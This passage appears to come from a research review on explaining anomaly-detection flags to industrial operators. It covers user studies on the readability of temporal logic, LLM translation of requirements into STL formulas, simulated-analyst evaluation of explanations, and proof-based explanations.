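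All five operators found the dashboard very helpful. They all gave the chart of sensor contributions the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the comparison of actual and normal curves, since their existing screens don't show the two together. The operators said the list of alarms would save them from searching for the relevant ones by hand, though the researchers had doubted it would add anything.

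These are opinions about what would help. The study didn't have the operators diagnose anomalies with and without the explanations, and it didn't measure their accuracy or speed. The dashboard ran on exported data, not in the live plant, so the study doesn't show that the explanations changed any decisions.

Dix and colleagues report no cases of operators misreading an explanation, but the interviews weren't designed to detect any. The closest problem they found was that the sensor names are industry-standard codes, which a young field operator can't be expected to understand at a glance. The researchers later added decoded names and a short text summary, neither of which the operators had rated.

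The "normal" curve could also mislead operators. Autoencoders sometimes reconstruct a sensor's abnormal data well. The two curves would then nearly coincide, and an operator might wrongly rule out that sensor. A test with known faults would show how often this happens.

The operators were more worried about giving feedback. The dashboard lets them reject a flag, and the researchers planned to use this feedback to retrain the detector. Some operators feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything, which could teach the detector to ignore real anomalies. The operators also agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

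### Can people read temporal logic?

Researchers often present temporal logic as readable because its operators resemble words such as "always" and "eventually". *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls it "compact and interpretable", but also says that writing formulas is complex and error-prone for non-experts. Ferfoglia and colleagues measured the readability of their formulas by counting the operators, comparisons and variables.

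In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable. None of the papers had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw 30 situations from a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with an STL formula that limited how the blue team could move. A formula was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game for blue. It was invalid if a plan that satisfied it could lose, or if no plan could satisfy it. Participants chose which of these three cases applied and rated their confidence.

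Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored slightly better. Participants were biased towards approving formulas, and were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose.

The pump-stop rule has this kind of gap. Its 38-second limit on draining seems to protect against an overfull tank, but a pump that never stops satisfies the rule even while the tank overflows. To notice this, an engineer has to look for a bad recording that the rule allows, which is harder than thinking of a good one.

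People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not their answers were right. The length and nesting of a formula had no significant effect on accuracy, although all the formulas were fairly small. Counting symbols may therefore be a poor way to predict whether people will understand a short formula.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on these results with a teaching technique in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas in a similar game, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". Two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A program checked the paths for one of these groups.

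| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. With about 14 people per group after excluding eight who gave up, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew violated the formula. When a formula was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had probably found some winning paths and stopped looking for a losing one.

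Both experiments asked people to consider every possible plan, which is harder than checking whether one flagged recording violates a formula. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic checked individual recordings. These participants did better, but they again had more trouble with recordings that violated the formula, which are the ones an engineer would be asked to look at. In one round, correct answers about these recordings didn't significantly outnumber wrong ones.

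*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to ask questions about how a program behaves. The questions were formulas in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite recordings. Participants interpreted and formulated them much more accurately than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many felt unsure at first, mainly because of the long instructions, but most said they understood quickly once they tried the interface. So people can learn to use some temporal logic with suitable software, but the study doesn't show that they could read a formula mined from a plant's recordings.

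Examples may help more than longer instructions. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find recordings that only just satisfy a formula, because these recordings show what the formula permits. For the pump-stop rule, one such recording would show a tank taking 37 seconds to drain. An engineer who thinks that is too slow can see at once that the limit is wrong.

### Does translation into plain language help?

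Siu and colleagues showed some of the formulas as English text, with each statement on its own line. Participants preferred this version to the raw formulas and to decision trees. But it didn't make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only difficulty.

Plain wording can introduce mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often relied on the shortcuts people use in everyday language instead of reasoning logically. Hurley and colleagues left out translations for this reason.

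Recent work on translating in the opposite direction, from language to STL, shows where everyday wording is ambiguous. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to turn written requirements into formulas and compared it with larger commercial models. People checked each model's translations of 100 English and 100 Chinese requirements, and accepted any formula with the intended meaning.

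| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50% | 51% |

Newer models may do better, but the kinds of error are still informative. The researchers analysed 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model used the wrong temporal operator, often because it took a phrase such as "surges past" to mean the moment of crossing a threshold. About 35% had errors in numbers or units, and about 35% had ambiguous signal names. Some had more than one kind of error.

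Suppose the requirement for the tank is "if the level rises above 70 cm, the alarm sounds", and a recording starts at 75 cm and stays there with the alarm silent. If "rises above" means "is above", the recording violates the requirement. If it means "crosses", the recording satisfies the requirement, because the level never crosses 70 cm. An engineer who reads the English sentence has to choose between these meanings, as the translation program does, and may choose wrongly.

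Another error changed when a requirement applied. During a two-minute antenna manoeuvre, the pitch had to return below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees. ReasonSTL's formula checked this only at the start, so the pitch could have stayed at 0.9 degrees from the second minute onwards without violating the formula. The pump-stop rule would fail in the same way if a translation dropped "whenever".

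Ye and colleagues consider their model's accuracy too low for unsupervised use in safety-critical systems and recommend that experts review its formulas. But *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that non-experts can't easily tell whether a formula matches a requirement. It suggests explaining which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and drawing the formula as a timeline.

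These error rates don't apply to explanations, which need translation from STL into natural language. A fixed template for each operator would avoid a language model's errors, but the resulting text would resemble the English text that didn't improve accuracy.

### Simulated analysts

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Siddiqui and colleagues used a simulated analyst. Each explanation is an ordered list of readings, which the simulated analyst sees one at a time. After each reading, a random forest trained on correctly labelled cases estimates the probability that the case is normal. The analyst detects the anomaly when this probability falls to a threshold. The explanation's score is the number of readings needed, averaged over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

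Suppose the estimate for the flagged tank is 0.25 after the analyst sees the level and 0.08 after the analyst also sees the pressure. One reading is enough for the threshold of 0.3, and the other two thresholds need two readings each. A lower score is better, and the score here is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.7.

In tests on more than 10,000 benchmarks derived from seven datasets, all the explanation methods did better than showing the readings in random order. On a separate set of network intrusions with 41 features, the best methods needed only about one feature on average.

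The score measures how quickly an explanation presents convincing evidence of a real anomaly. The researchers averaged it only over true anomalies, so it doesn't cover false alarms. They acknowledge that such explanations may not help an analyst clear normal cases. An explanation that starts with the most suspicious readings could even make a harmless case look worse. The simulated analyst never misunderstands a reading or runs out of time, and it doesn't have to find the fault. It learned from labelled anomalies, which few plants have many of.

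Siddiqui and colleagues note that a different type of model might give different results. In *CoAX*, Lim (2026) built models of the strategies people use when they reason with feature-importance explanations. These models matched people's decisions better than ordinary machine-learning models did, so they might simulate analysts more realistically. They would still need checking against people who handle flags.

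### Proofs have yet to reach the control room

No published study appears to have tested proof-based explanations with people who handle anomaly flags. The closest is *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), which surveyed automotive engineers at Bosch about counterexamples from a model checker. The engineers were more comfortable with an explained counterexample than with the raw output, but they already knew formal methods, and the study collected their impressions without a separate control group. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) reports a much larger study of logic-style explanations, which measured trust, confidence, preference and perceived accuracy among 1,324 members of the general public.

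People may find these explanations difficult to use. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that sufficient explanations can be too large for people to take in. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations made users slower and less satisfied. One flag can also have many valid explanations, and the smallest change that would clear it may be physically impossible.

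Contrastive explanations may be more useful for some tasks than for others. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* mentions a study of self-driving vehicles in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. They did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss, a task somewhat similar to finding a fault.

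A direct test would show engineers flags from their own plant, including both real faults and false alarms. Some engineers would see only the flag and its score, others a feature-importance chart, and others a sufficient or contrastive explanation. The false alarms would be especially important, because an engineer who sees a proof that the detector had to raise the flag may take it as proof that the equipment is faulty.
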